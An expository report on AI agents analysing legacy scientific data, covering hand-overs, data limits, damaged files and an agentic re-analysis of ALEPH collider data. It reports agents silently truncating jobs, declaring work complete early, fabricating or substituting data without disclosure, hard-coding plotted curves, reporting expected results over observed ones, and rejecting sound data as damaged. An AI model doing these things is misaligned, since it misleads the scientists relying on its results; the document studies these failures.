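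If an analysis agent noticed that a sensor's readings jumped in July but reported only the yearly mean in its summary, the agents in later cycles would have no reason to look at July. A scientist could still find the jump in the notebook behind the result, because each statement in a Kosmos report cites either a paper or the notebook with the code. But that takes time, and the scientist would need a reason to open that notebook.

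In Just Furnish Context, the fresh agents that take over at each phase have a shared log as well as the written documents. Agents can add entries to the log but not delete them. The log records failed approaches and why they failed, which should stop a fresh agent from repeating them. The coordinating agent never writes analysis code or reads full data files. A new phase cannot start until the previous one has produced its document and passed a review. This arrangement prevents the empty hand-overs that Sehgal and colleagues found, but a document can still omit a single important detail.

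There seems to be no published comparison of the two designs on the same data. Kosmos's design is better suited to exploring many questions at once, and the phases of Just Furnish Context are better suited to making one careful measurement. For a large legacy file, either design would benefit from requiring every hand-over to state which files the agent opened, how many rows it used, which dates those rows covered and what it left out. A program can fill in most of these entries, so they need not depend on what the agent chooses to mention.

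### How much data current systems handle

In November 2025, Kosmos could handle datasets of up to about 5 gigabytes, but it handled raw images and raw sequencing files poorly. It could not fetch public data then, but by January 2026 it could search for and download public datasets (Yiu and Mitchener, 2026, *Expanding Kosmos' Data Access Capabilities*). The size limit appears not to have changed. Edison Scientific's *Best Practices for Optimizing Kosmos Workflows* allows hundreds of files but recommends keeping the total below 5 gigabytes uncompressed and advises against giving Kosmos raw sequencing or imaging data to process.

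Even the smallest dataset in BixBench3, at 7 gigabytes, is over this limit. Anyone whose archive exceeds it has to shrink the data first, for example by averaging readings or choosing which ones to keep. Those choices can change the findings. Mitchener and colleagues report that early runs for three of their seven discoveries gave different results depending on how people had prepared the data. They also got the best results when data was clearly labelled and properly normalised, which is not the case for many legacy files.

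General-purpose agents can work with much larger files because they leave the data on disk and write programs to process it, but the results can be poor. Koch and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the average score was 37% on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes of data, 34% on those with 50 to 100 gigabytes, and 10% on those with more. They suggest that large datasets and long analyses give early errors more time to accumulate, and that models have trouble staying coherent over long contexts.

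Hardware limits may be partly responsible. Each agent had 128 gigabytes of memory, a 500-gigabyte disk and a 24-hour time limit. Sequencing files usually come compressed, so an agent that unpacked a 200-gigabyte dataset could fill the disk before it had properly begun the analysis. A careful agent would process one sample at a time and delete the temporary files. This is ordinary data management, which a larger context window would do little to improve.

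At the European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, some datasets approach a petabyte, which is a million gigabytes. *From Overload to Insights* (Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs code on the laboratory's computing cluster, where the data are already stored. The first prototype wrote code to load and plot a dataset, but some of it failed with visible errors because it called library functions incorrectly. Access to a dataset is therefore not evidence that an agent can analyse it.

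### Unfinished jobs and how to detect them

An agent may also analyse part of a large file and present the result as if it covered the whole file. Trehan and Chopra's coding agent sometimes treated a long-running job as a fault, then switched to a simpler method or to a "sample" or "test" mode. This caused failures later in the work. An agent that did the same with a legacy file could present the result of a ten-minute trial as that of the full ten-hour analysis.

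Koch and colleagues had a language model label the failures in each attempt at their tasks. "Incomplete data" meant the agent used fewer samples, conditions or measurements than the task specified, even if the smaller analysis ran without trouble. "Premature termination" meant it stopped before writing all the required outputs, sometimes after declaring the work complete. Premature termination was about twice as common in the lowest-scoring group as across all attempts, and only one of the 65 highest-scoring attempts ended this way. Some agents filled the gaps with invented or placeholder values, which are harder to notice than a missing file.

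*DAComp* (2025), a test of data-analysis agents, describes an agent that left out two of the required data sources and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, so 23% were missing. A simple count would have exposed the error, provided the checker knew the right number in advance. That number might come from a catalogue, a logbook or the rate at which the instrument took readings.

The light sensor took one reading per second for 365 days, so its file should have 31,536,000 rows. Suppose the station's printed annual report gives the sum of the properly calibrated readings, 3.154 billion. The next table compares a correct analysis with four faulty ones.

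| What the program did | Rows used | Dates covered | Sum of readings (billions) | Monthly means |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Corrected for the gain | 31,536,000 | 1 Jan–31 Dec | 3.154 | 100 all year |
| Missed the change in gain | 31,536,000 | 1 Jan–31 Dec | 3.469 | Jump to about 120 in July |
| Missed it and lost October | 28,857,600 | 1 Jan–31 Dec | 3.148 | Same jump, October blank |
| Missed it, lost October and counted August twice | 31,536,000 | 1 Jan–31 Dec | 3.469 | Same jump, October blank |
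| Stopped at noon on 2 July | 15,768,000 | 1 Jan–2 July | 1.577 | 100, blank after July |

Checking the row count detects the early stop. It also detects the missing October, unless a duplicate of August brings the count back to the expected total. Checking the first and last dates detects only the early stop. The program that stopped early still got the correct mean of 100, so a plausible answer isn't evidence that the job finished.

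The sum reveals the change in gain only because the annual report provides an independent figure to compare it with. Adding up the same file again would still give 3.469 billion. Even a comparison with the independent figure can miss errors. When the program missed the change in gain and also lost October's data, the two errors almost cancelled, and the sum came within 0.2% of the correct total.

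The monthly means show a change in July in all three faulty analyses that used the second half of the year. Counting each month's rows would also reveal the second copy of August. Neither check proves that the gain changed, since the light might really have become brighter. But a jump of exactly 20% from one second to the next would be a good reason to look for the technician's notes.

Seasonal changes in daylight could hide a 20% step in the monthly means, but daily means would show it more clearly. A table with the date, row count, minimum, mean and maximum for each day would have 365 lines of perhaps 40 characters, or under 4,000 tokens, compared with 200 million for the full file. The harness that Sehgal and colleagues studied would still cut this table off at 6,000 characters, on 30 May, nearly five weeks before the gain changed. The program should therefore save the whole table to disk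 and print only the days with missing rows or a sudden jump.

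## Unusual measurements and damaged files

Suppose a laboratory measured zinc in a river once a month for a year. Eleven readings are 15 micrograms per litre, and the June reading is 150. An agent can accept the June reading, correct it, leave it out, or report that there is no reliable value for June.

Suppose a river's monthly zinc readings are usually about 15, but the June reading is 150. If someone misplaced a decimal point, the agent should correct the reading to 15.0, because accepting 150 would raise the yearly mean from 15 to about 26. If a factory spilled zinc into the river that month, 150 is the most important number in the file, and correcting or omitting it would delete the finding. If the sample bottle was dirty, the river's zinc level in June is unknown, and the agent should leave the value blank. But an agent that leaves a blank whenever a reading looks odd will never report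 a spill.

An unusually high reading at a river monitoring station could reflect a real spill or a misplaced decimal point, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone. A spill would probably also raise the readings at the next station downstream, and the laboratory's notebook might show where the decimal point belonged. Such evidence is often missing for legacy data.

A language model may also explain away an odd result. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate-information service that sent latitude and longitude to a biodiversity database in the wrong order for more than two years, so it retrieved species lists for the wrong locations. When a deep-sea fish appeared in the results for an inland garden, the model interpreted it as a sign that the sea was nearby. Reviewers repeatedly passed such outputs, and the error was discovered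 only when someone inspected the code.

### Repairing a failed fit

*Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Ogawa, 2026) tested an agent on this choice between accepting, repairing and declining. The test used 203 thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor, from an earlier project in which an automated system chose the growth conditions. Each film had a spectrum showing how much light it transmitted at each photon energy.

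A perfect crystal absorbs almost no light below a threshold energy called the band gap, but in a real film absorption tails off gradually below the gap. The Urbach energy is the drop in photon energy over which absorption in this tail falls by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). A higher value usually means a more disordered film.

A fixed Python script calculates it in three steps. It first converts the transmitted fraction *T* into an absorption coefficient, α = −ln(*T*)/*d*, where *d* is the film's thickness. It then estimates the band gap from the steep part of the spectrum. Finally, it fits a straight line to the points just below the gap:

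ln α = *E*/*E*<sub>U</sub> + *C*

Here *E* is the photon energy, *E*<sub>U</sub> is the Urbach energy and *C* is a constant. The slope of the line is 1/*E*<sub>U</sub>. A wrong thickness changes only *C*, so it does not affect the value of *E*<sub>U</sub>.

The script accepts a line if it rises, covers at least eight points and has an *R*² of at least 0.995. *R*² is the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for. If the line fails, the script widens the range of energies (the fitting window) and tries again. The script produced a value for 183 films and failed for 20.

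The agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, ran the script on each spectrum in a fresh session, without access to the web or earlier results. It then had to accept the script's value, repair the analysis or return no value. It could not alter the data or the definition of the Urbach energy, and it had three attempts at a repair. The main settings it could change were these:

| Setting | Original script | Limit for the agent |
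|---|---|---|
| Minimum *R*² | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| Top of the fitting window | 0.03 eV below the gap | 0 to 0.08 eV below the gap |
| Greatest width of the window | 0.40 eV | 0.40 eV |

The agent kept all 183 of the script's values, repaired 16 of the 20 failures and declined to give a value for the other 4. Nine repairs only lowered the required *R*², three only changed the window, and four did both.

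The refusals look sensible. One spectrum had several broad shoulders instead of a clear absorption edge, so a line fitted to part of it would have had no physical meaning. Two others had a clear edge, but the points below it followed a curve, and the best permitted fits reached an *R*² of only 0.981 and 0.978.

The 16 repairs are harder to assess because the agent itself judged whether they had succeeded. It checked that the fitted points lay next to the absorption edge and that small shifts of the window barely changed the result. Wakabayashi and Ogawa did not compare the repaired values with an expert's choices or with another kind of measurement. The 80% recovery rate is therefore the share of failures for which the agent found a value that passed its own checks, and some of those values may be wrong.

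The repaired value for film 177 is the most doubtful. The agent needed all three attempts and ended with an Urbach energy of 1,573 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt), 2.7 times the next-highest repaired value. The fit used nine points covering 0.072 eV. At such a high Urbach energy, absorption rises by less than 5% over that range, compared with 43% for a film at 200 meV, so a small distortion of the spectrum could change the result greatly. This film raises the average of the 16 repaired values from 326 to 404 meV. The agent noted that wider windows showed a curve, but a program that extracted only the number would miss that warning.

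At least five of the accepted fits had *R*² values between 0.989 and 0.990, so a slightly stricter limit would have ruled them out. Wakabayashi and Ogawa don't explain why they set the limit at 0.989. They already knew this set of films from the earlier project, so a new set would be a fairer test.

The agent examined the 183 values that the script produced and rejected none, although its instructions allowed it to. All the values may have been sound, or the agent may tend to accept any fit that passes. The study can't show which is true. Wakabayashi and Ogawa acknowledge that they did not establish whether the agent can recognise a fit that runs normally but gives a physically wrong value.

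A bad reference measurement can distort the Urbach energy and still leave a good fit. Suppose a film has a true Urbach energy of 200 meV and transmits 72% of the light at the bottom of the fitting window and 61% at the top. If the bad reference lowered every transmission reading by a tenth of its value, the script would return about 250 meV, with an *R*² above 0.999. The agent would have little reason to reject the spectrum, since its instructions rightly warned against doing so merely because the overall transmission was low. A better test would mix a few faulty spectra like this one in with the good ones and count how many of the faulty ones the agent accepted.

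### A routine sample from a contract laboratory

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a test on instrument files from a laboratory that analyses compounds for other companies. Claude Opus 5 received the raw files for one routine quality-control sample, with short requests to process them and no access to the manufacturers' software.

One file came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique that records radio signals from hydrogen atoms in a sample held in a strong magnetic field. Processing turns these signals into a series of peaks. A peak's position depends on what the hydrogen atoms are attached to, and its area depends on how many there are. Chemists use the peaks to check that they have made the right molecule.

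The other file came from liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS). A column separates the sample's components, a detector measures how much ultraviolet light each one absorbs, and a mass spectrometer measures their molecular masses. The usual estimate of purity is the main component's share of the total ultraviolet absorption.

Claude took 23 minutes for the NMR file and 19 for the LC-MS file. Its hydrogen counts were within 0.08 of the laboratory's for every peak, and it calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The time saving is less clear. Anthropic says the usual analysis takes half an hour to an hour per sample, but according to the laboratory's records, hands-on processing of an NMR spectrum takes about two minutes. The laboratory's finished report took four days, mostly because of waiting and other work.

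The most useful result for people with old instrument files is that Claude worked out how the LC-MS format, which has no public documentation, stores its numbers. To check its decoding, Claude added up the readings in each of the 2,664 scans, and the sums matched the totals the instrument had recorded. This check would expose most decoding mistakes, including reading large positive numbers as negative, but it only works if the instrument saved its own totals, which not all do.

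Claude also initially reported a result it expected instead of what the data showed. It had flagged four broad peaks as hydrogen atoms probably attached to nitrogen or oxygen, and suggested adding heavy water, which should make such peaks shrink or vanish. The laboratory had already done this. When Claude received the new file, it first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, as it had predicted, but found during its self-check that only two had.

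Agreement on a routine sample is little evidence of accuracy on unusual ones, because almost any reasonable method gives the same result when one large peak stands alone. Suppose 6 percentage points of the 96.4% came from an impurity that left the column at the same time as the product. Claude and the laboratory would both count it as product and still agree. They would also both miss an impurity that absorbed no ultraviolet light. If one sample in fifty were unusual, there would be a 98% chance that a test of one sample didn't include an unusual one.

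### Damaged files and false alarms

Several groups have deliberately damaged files to test whether agents notice. *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent running GPT-5.2 damaged files for ten biological analyses, and the agent noticed the damage in seven.

In three of those seven, the agent worked around the problem, for example by running a different analysis or downloading fresh reference data. In a fourth, it continued until a later program failed. It ended two early, one because the sequences were unusable. A workaround can be a good repair if the agent reports it, because the reader needs to know that the result no longer comes from the original files.

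The agent's three failures to detect damaged files were more serious. In one, Fa and colleagues had scrambled the metadata so that it contradicted the instructions, and the agent used it and produced wrong results. The files it missed generally still opened and looked normal to software, whereas some of those it caught were so badly damaged that the software would have stopped anyway. Fa and colleagues also added an irrelevant decoy file to each task, and the agent wrongly used it in two of the ten. In one of these, it had selected every file with a certain ending, including one from the wrong organism. They ran each test once, on a model that is now about a year old, so seven out of ten is only a rough guide.

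Agents can also be too suspicious of sound data. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on real biological datasets, most of which had a planted defect, such as contamination or gene positions from the wrong version of a reference genome. The agents earned perfect scores in 60.8% of these data-checking tests, but they correctly accepted the undamaged datasets in only 19 of 64 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest average score for data checking, did so in one of its eight attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did so in five.

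This would be a problem in a real archive, where most files are probably sound. If 50 of 1,000 files were damaged, an agent that caught 45 of them but also rejected 70% of the good files would raise 710 alarms, of which only about one in sixteen would be real. A scientist who checked the first few dozen would soon stop reading them. The false-alarm rate in practice may well be lower, since each model was tested on only eight undamaged datasets, but a test that used only damaged datasets would have missed the problem.

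An agent may find a real problem without reflecting it in its conclusions, so a warning in its log is not enough. In a separate set of analysis tasks, Huang and colleagues gave agents full marks for recognising a problem in 425 cases. In 126 of these (29.6%), the agents earned only half marks for reflecting the problem in their conclusions. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that in 82.5% of 800 research runs, the agent identified a critical flaw in its own work but still reported the same conclusion. An AI judge assigned these labels, and Fei and colleagues have less confidence in this type of label than in most others.

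One simple protection is to check a file's hash, a short code calculated from every byte in the file. If the file changes, the hash will almost certainly change too. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) includes a task in which a downloaded dataset has the wrong hash and the agent is supposed to stop. Checking the hash works well for new downloads, but it can't reveal damage that happened before anyone calculated the hash, which is common with old files.

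### Invented substitutes for missing data

An agent that cannot get the data it needs may substitute something else. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how this depends on the type of fault. They gave four agents 30 tasks and introduced different failures in files, databases and other tools. Each task could still be solved correctly another way.

| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer given as fact | Failure admitted or no answer |
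|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only part of the data returned | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| File not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Partial data did the most damage because nothing looked wrong. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues count this answer as a fabrication, although the agent had correctly added up the rows it received. The distinction hardly matters to anyone using the result, but it affects how to prevent the error, since telling an agent to be honest won't help if it doesn't know that rows are missing.

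Using a second model to supervise the agents and code to compare their answers with the tool outputs reduced wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% across all faults. But the code could not catch the sales error without an independent row count. The agents in this study were small or older models, except perhaps DeepSeek-V4, which gave the fewest wrong answers (5.5%).

Agents have also invented whole files. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, asked 11 models to download and analyse documents that did not exist. On average, the models created a fake document in 45% of attempts without disclosing it. When the requested file was unreadable and there was a similarly named file next to it, they used the other file in 54% of attempts without saying so.

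These percentages come from 2025 models and are mainly of historical interest, but two follow-up experiments on three of the models are still useful. Explicitly telling the models not to guess and to report problems reduced the rate of undisclosed failures from 64–83% to 25–50%. Removing the requirement to answer in a fixed format reduced it from 88–95% to 48–73%. If a form accepts only a number, the model cannot use it to report that the file would not open, so the form should include a way to do so.

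Models now seem to differ greatly in how often they invent results. Fei and colleagues found made-up results in 3 of 100 runs for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-max. In *OmicsBench* (2026), a test on biological data, synthetic or placeholder output accounted for 20% of the failures recorded for Grok 4.3 and at most 7% for any other system. These percentages are shares of each system's failures, so they don't show how often it invented data overall.

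Kuznetsov and colleagues give examples from their own climate and environmental research systems. After a failed download, agents filled variables named like climate-model output with random numbers. In another session, an agent blocked by a paywall made up the data it could not download. A third system received an empty table and still wrote a fluent answer. These incidents don't show how common the behaviour is, because the group collected them as illustrations.

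Some substitutes are real data, which makes them harder to spot. In one case, a user selected ten climate models for a regional study, including three high-resolution ones chosen because they represented the local mountains properly. The agent replaced those three with standard-resolution versions and presented the results as coming from the ten selected models. The results all came from genuine simulations, but the three replacements didn't represent the mountains properly.

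Kuznetsov and colleagues have since banned synthetic substitutes. A tool that cannot reach its source must report the failure and name what is missing, and a program scans the agents' code and stops the run if it finds random numbers used in place of model output. The scan would not catch data invented without random numbers. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce physics papers, describes an agent whose simulation did not work properly. The agent's plotting scripts bypassed the simulation and drew the curves from an exponential formula with hard-coded constants.

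## Re-analysing collider data from the 1990s

Between 1989 and 2000, the LEP collider collided electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, inside four detectors called ALEPH, DELPHI, L3 and OPAL. Two groups of physicists have recently had AI agents re-analyse the ALEPH data. In *Agentic AI*, Badea, Chen and Lee (2026) describe directing agents step by step through one measurement. Moreno and colleagues gave agents a prompt and left them to work until a human approval step near the end. Both groups mostly repeated the original physicists' published measurements so they could compare the results.

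### What survives of the experiments

Collisions between electrons and positrons are easier to analyse than collisions between protons, because protons are made of smaller particles and leave more debris when they collide. No collider working today produces electron-positron collisions at LEP's energies.

The data are in better shape than the software that reads them. The ALEPH collaboration last validated its programs on a version of Linux that lost support in 2020, so anyone running them now has to recreate that system on a modern computer. *LEP Data@EDM4hep* (Fanini, Ganis and Maggi, 2026) describes doing this to convert ALEPH events to a current format. A Fortran 77 program wrote each event to a text file as whole numbers, and a modern program converted them back to decimals or letters where necessary.

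To test the conversion, they applied the same selection to about 350,000 events in both versions. Fewer than 0.002% of the events, or at most about seven, passed in one version but not the other. These differences arose because the converted files lack small corrections that ALEPH's software makes when it reads the data. In one event, a particle's momentum was 3.005 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) in the old software and 2.994 GeV in the new, and the selection required more than 3 GeV. A test like this reveals a missing correction only when the correction would move an event across a threshold. Many other events probably have slightly different values, which could matter in a very precise measurement.

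The converted files seem sound for routine use. *Modern jet flavour tagging in hadronic Z decays with archived ALEPH data* (2026) started from about nine million events recorded in 1994 and found good agreement between the converted data and ALEPH's simulation in basic quantities such as jet energy.

The worst gap is in simulation. To correct for what a detector misses, physicists generate artificial collisions and pass them through a simulated detector. Badea, Baty and colleagues (2025) report in *Unbinned measurement of thrust in e+e- collisions at √s = 91.2 GeV* that the ALEPH detector simulation is not available for making new events, and that archived simulated events that match the data exist only for 1994. The gap is smaller for DELPHI, because CERN (2024) released the experiment's simulation and reconstruction code along with the data.

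A physicist had already preprocessed the files he gave Moreno and colleagues, so their agents did not have to deal with the original ALEPH format. The results are therefore evidence about how agents analyse LEP data, but provide little evidence about whether agents could have recovered the data from the old files.

### Thrust and the selection of events

Badea, Chen and Lee chose to measure thrust, which describes how closely the particles from a collision line up along a single axis:

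*T* = max<sub>**n**</sub> ( Σ |**p**<sub>*i*</sub> · **n**| / Σ |**p**<sub>*i*</sub>| )

Here **p**<sub>*i*</sub> is the momentum of particle *i* and **n** is a direction. The top of the fraction adds up how much of each momentum points along **n**, forwards or backwards, and the bottom adds up the magnitudes of the momenta. The thrust is the fraction's largest value over all directions **n**. Two particles flying apart in exactly opposite directions have a thrust of 1, and particles spread evenly in all directions have a thrust of 0.5. Three particles of equal momentum, 120 degrees apart, have a thrust of 2/3.

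At LEP, a Z particle often decayed into a quark and an antiquark, which produced two opposite sprays of particles, called jets. If the quark or antiquark radiated a gluon, a third jet could appear and lower the thrust. The spread of thrust values therefore depends on the strong coupling, which is the strength of the force between quarks and gluons. A recent value derived from thrust is 0.1136 ± 0.0012, while the world average is 0.1180 ± 0.0009. The gap is about three times the combined uncertainty, and physicists do not know why.

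The agents, running in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, wrote all the analysis code. The physicists supplied the data, ALEPH's published thrust paper, notes on the file format and calibration, and older code for selecting events and calculating thrust. They supplied no code for correcting for detector effects or estimating systematic uncertainties. For each step, the physicists wrote a prompt with the goal and the conditions the result had to meet, then reviewed the output.

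An event needed at least five good charged tracks, at least 13 particles in total and at least 15 GeV of energy in charged particles. It also had to point well inside the detector. About 1.326 million of the 1.365 million events (97%) passed. The physicists compared the counts after each requirement with ALEPH's published counts.

The physicists also looked at how the particles were distributed around the beam. Collisions have no preferred direction around it, so the distribution should be nearly flat, but the data had an excess at one angle. They traced the excess to a region of the detector and corrected it before continuing. A count of selected events would probably not have revealed this problem. A separate requirement removed neutral particles from a narrow band where the calorimeter, which measures their energy, was known to register spurious ones.

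In the simulated events, photons and neutral hadrons (uncharged particles made of quarks) also bunch at certain angles around the beam, even in the files that should describe the particles before they reach the detector. The agents attribute this to the 1990s program that generated the collisions, but that is doubtful because such a program should not favour any angle either. The files may already include some effect of the detector. The effect on the thrust measurement is probably small, since rotating a whole event around the beam doesn't change its thrust.

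### Correcting for the detector

A detector misses some particles and mismeasures others. If it missed one of the three equal particles in the example above, the thrust would rise from 0.67 to 0.87. The agents sorted events into bins 0.01 wide, so this event would land about 20 bins too high. Most errors are much smaller, but in the simulation only 33% of events stayed in their original bin.

Unfolding is the correction for this. It uses simulated events to estimate how often an event from each true bin ends up in each measured bin, then works backwards from the measured counts. The agents used iterative Bayesian unfolding, which begins with the simulation's guess at the true counts and improves it in rounds. Leaving aside events that the detector loses entirely, each round calculates

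new *N*<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *M*<sub>*i*</sub> × ( *R*<sub>*ij*</sub> *N*<sub>*j*</sub> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *R*<sub>*ik*</sub> *N*<sub>*k*</sub> )

where *N*<sub>*j*</sub> is the current estimate for true bin *j*, *M*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of events measured in bin *i*, and *R*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the chance that an event from true bin *j* ends up in measured bin *i*. The fraction in brackets is the share of measured bin *i* that probably came from true bin *j*.

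In an invented example with 1,000 events and two bins, 300 events are truly at low thrust and 700 at high thrust. The detector puts 70% of the low events and 80% of the high ones in the right bin, so it records 350 low and 650 high. The simulation predicts 400 low events. Starting from that prediction, the first round assigns 70% of the 350 and 20% of the 650 to the low bin, which makes 375. Starting the second round from 375 gives 356, and by the fifth round the estimate is 325.

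The estimate is still 8% too high because it started from a wrong guess. More rounds would bring it closer to 300, but with real data they also amplify random fluctuations, so physicists stop early. Badea and colleagues' agents stopped after five rounds and checked that stopping after four or six changed the answer by less than 1% in most of the range. A small difference between rounds does not guarantee a small error. In the invented example, the fourth and fifth rounds differ by only about 2%, much less than the remaining 8% error.

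Changing the starting guess is a better test. The agents reweighted the old simulated events to match each of three modern simulation programs and repeated the unfolding each time. They took the largest change in each bin as an uncertainty, and this was the largest uncertainty across the central range. They could not vary the detector in the same way because only one detector simulation exists.

The physicists also required the agents to pass the unfolded result back through the simulated detector and recover the measured data. This check can expose mistakes in the unfolding code but not a faulty detector simulation, because the same fault would affect both the unfolding and the check.

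### Agreement with the published thrust result

The agents estimated other uncertainties by repeating the analysis with different requirements for tracks and events, and with altered energies for neutral particles. Together these were typically 5–15% in the central range, while the statistical uncertainty was below 2%. The agents also tried removing neutral particles, which shifted the result by about 23%. The physicists agreed that this shift should not count as an uncertainty, because thrust calculated from charged particles alone is a different quantity. Including it as a precaution would have made the measurement look much less precise than it was.

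Badea and colleagues used chi-squared per degree of freedom for the comparison with ALEPH's 2004 publication. This roughly means dividing the difference in each bin by its uncertainty, squaring the result, and averaging the squares. A value near 1 is normal when the uncertainties are the right size and the bins are independent. The value over 42 bins was 0.36, so the typical difference was only about 0.6 of its uncertainty. They also checked each bin's uncertainty for anything abnormal, especially in the highest bin, which contains the events closest to two perfectly narrow jets.

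If the 42 bins were independent and the uncertainties correct, a value as low as 0.36 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. But the bins aren't independent, since a change of simulation moves many of them together. The two measurements also share much of their data, and so many of the same random fluctuations. The low value is good evidence against a gross error, but weak evidence that the result is correct to within a few percent.

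A difference of a few percent may matter here. Badea and colleagues (2025) measured thrust in the same 1994 data with a different unfolding method, OmniFold, which is based on machine learning. They found a small but systematic shift towards lower thrust than in ALEPH's publication. The shift remained when they used iterative Bayesian unfolding, added data from 1995 or changed the algorithm for calculating thrust. ALEPH's result may have been slightly off, although the selection and procedure also differed. A shift in this direction might raise the value of the strong coupling and reduce the conflict with the world average.

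If the published numbers are wrong, an agent that matched them perfectly would have reproduced an error. The agents' thrust result also agreed with an OmniFold cross-check (chi-squared per degree of freedom of 0.66). The comparisons are probably too coarse to show which of the two answers is better. All three physicists who directed the agents had worked on the 2025 measurement, so they knew this dataset unusually well.

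Their review missed contradictions in the long note that the agents wrote to describe the analysis. One section lists the lack of a correction for initial-state radiation, in which an electron or positron emits a photon before the collision, as a gap relative to ALEPH's work. Later sections describe applying that correction to every result. The number of selected events is 1.33 million in one place and about 700,000 in another. These contradictions look like leftovers from earlier drafts, and the physicists list keeping scripts, outputs and text consistent among their recurring problems. Anyone reusing the measurement would have to check the code to find out whether it includes the radiation correction.

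In a follow-up talk, *Using Agentic AI Without Losing the Physics*, Badea, Bossi and colleagues (2026) recommend giving agents tasks small enough for a physicist to inspect. They also describe exploratory work on telling two kinds of particle apart in DELPHI data, where agents have fewer earlier analyses to follow.

### Nine results from short prompts

Moreno and colleagues gave their agents much larger tasks. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they present five analyses of ALEPH data and one of CMS data from the Large Hadron Collider, all done by Claude Opus 4.8. Each took roughly ten hours on a subscription costing about $200 a month. They also ran four DELPHI analyses with an older model but don't present their numbers.

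The prompts were short, but some contained expert knowledge. The CMS prompt included a warning that the public data lacked certain efficiency corrections, and a 10–15% uncertainty on an important background to allow for this. A DELPHI prompt included the published number of neutrino types, 2.9840 ± 0.0082. The agents working on ALEPH data could also search the old papers. The agents were therefore not working blind, although nothing suggests that they copied results.

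The six analyses produced nine single-number results that can be compared with a published value. The pull is the difference between the two values divided by their combined uncertainty. The last column gives the ratio of the agents' uncertainty to the published uncertainty.

| Quantity | Published | Agents | Pull | Ratio of uncertainties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Z mass (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | −0.6 | 13 |
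| Z width (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.451 ± 0.012 | −3.4 | 2.9 |
| Peak rate of Z decays to hadrons (nanobarns) | 41.559 ± 0.058 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | +1.3 | 12 |
| Types of light neutrino | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | −0.7 | 21 |
| Share of those decays that produce bottom quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | −0.1 | 16 |
| Forward–backward asymmetry of bottom quarks | 0.0927 ± 0.0052 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | −0.9 | 4.9 |
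| Weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.2369 ± 0.0047 | +0.8 | 5.2 |
| Strong coupling | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | −0.6 | 22 |
| Higgs signal strength | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 | 2.8 |

Eight of the nine pulls are between −2 and 2, the range physicists usually regard as agreement. The Higgs result shows how little this can mean. Signal strength is the observed rate of a process divided by the rate that theory predicts, in this case for Higgs particles decaying to pairs of tau particles. The pull is

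(1.20 − 1.01) / √(1.13² + 0.41²) = 0.19 / 1.20 = 0.16

The denominator is large mainly because the agents' own uncertainty is large, so any signal strength between −1.4 and 3.4 would have given a pull between −2 and 2. Even a signal strength of zero, meaning no such Higgs decays, would have given a pull of only −0.8. The small pull is compatible with a correct analysis, but also with many wrong ones.

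Some of the uncertainty was unavoidable because the agents had only 11.5 inverse femtobarns of CMS data (a measure of the number of collisions), while the published analysis used 19.7 from the same year plus data from the year before. The agents estimated that the full data, more simulated events and CMS's better control of systematic uncertainties would reduce the expected uncertainty from 1.20 to about 0.65. CMS achieved 0.41, and Moreno and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the method and design of the analysis.

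The peak rate of Z decays also passes by a lenient standard. The agents' value differs from ALEPH's by 16 times ALEPH's uncertainty, yet the pull is only 1.3. Physicists need to know how many collisions the accelerator delivered to turn a count of decays into a rate, and Moreno and colleagues say this calibration is hard to recover from LEP's public data. The thrust measurement doesn't need it because only the shape of the distribution matters.

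The agents estimated the number of neutrino types as 2.86 ± 0.17. Their uncertainty is 21 times ALEPH's, but the estimate is still about five uncertainties above two and more than six below four. If nobody had known the answer, this would have been good evidence for three types, provided that the uncertainty was right.

### Errors the agents found but did not always fix

The only clear disagreement is in the width of the Z. When physicists vary the collision energy, the rate of Z production rises to a peak near 91.2 GeV and then falls, and the width of this peak shows how quickly the Z decays. The agents' value was 1.8% too low, with a pull of −3.4.

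The agents explain in their own note that the share of events passing the selection varied slightly with the collision energy, and that they corrected for this imperfectly. If an analysis loses too many events on the sides of the peak, the peak looks narrower. In the simplest formula for the curve, which ignores radiation, an error of this size would result from losing an extra 2.6% of the events at 2 GeV from the peak, which would be easy to miss in a plot.

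The agents reported the problem but left the wrong value in place. Moreno and colleagues call this "correct diagnosis but deferred treatment" and consider it the most characteristic feature of the agents' work. Some repairs would have required another analysis of similar size, and the framework could not force the agents to do one. A wrong number with its cause explained is much better for readers than an unreported error.

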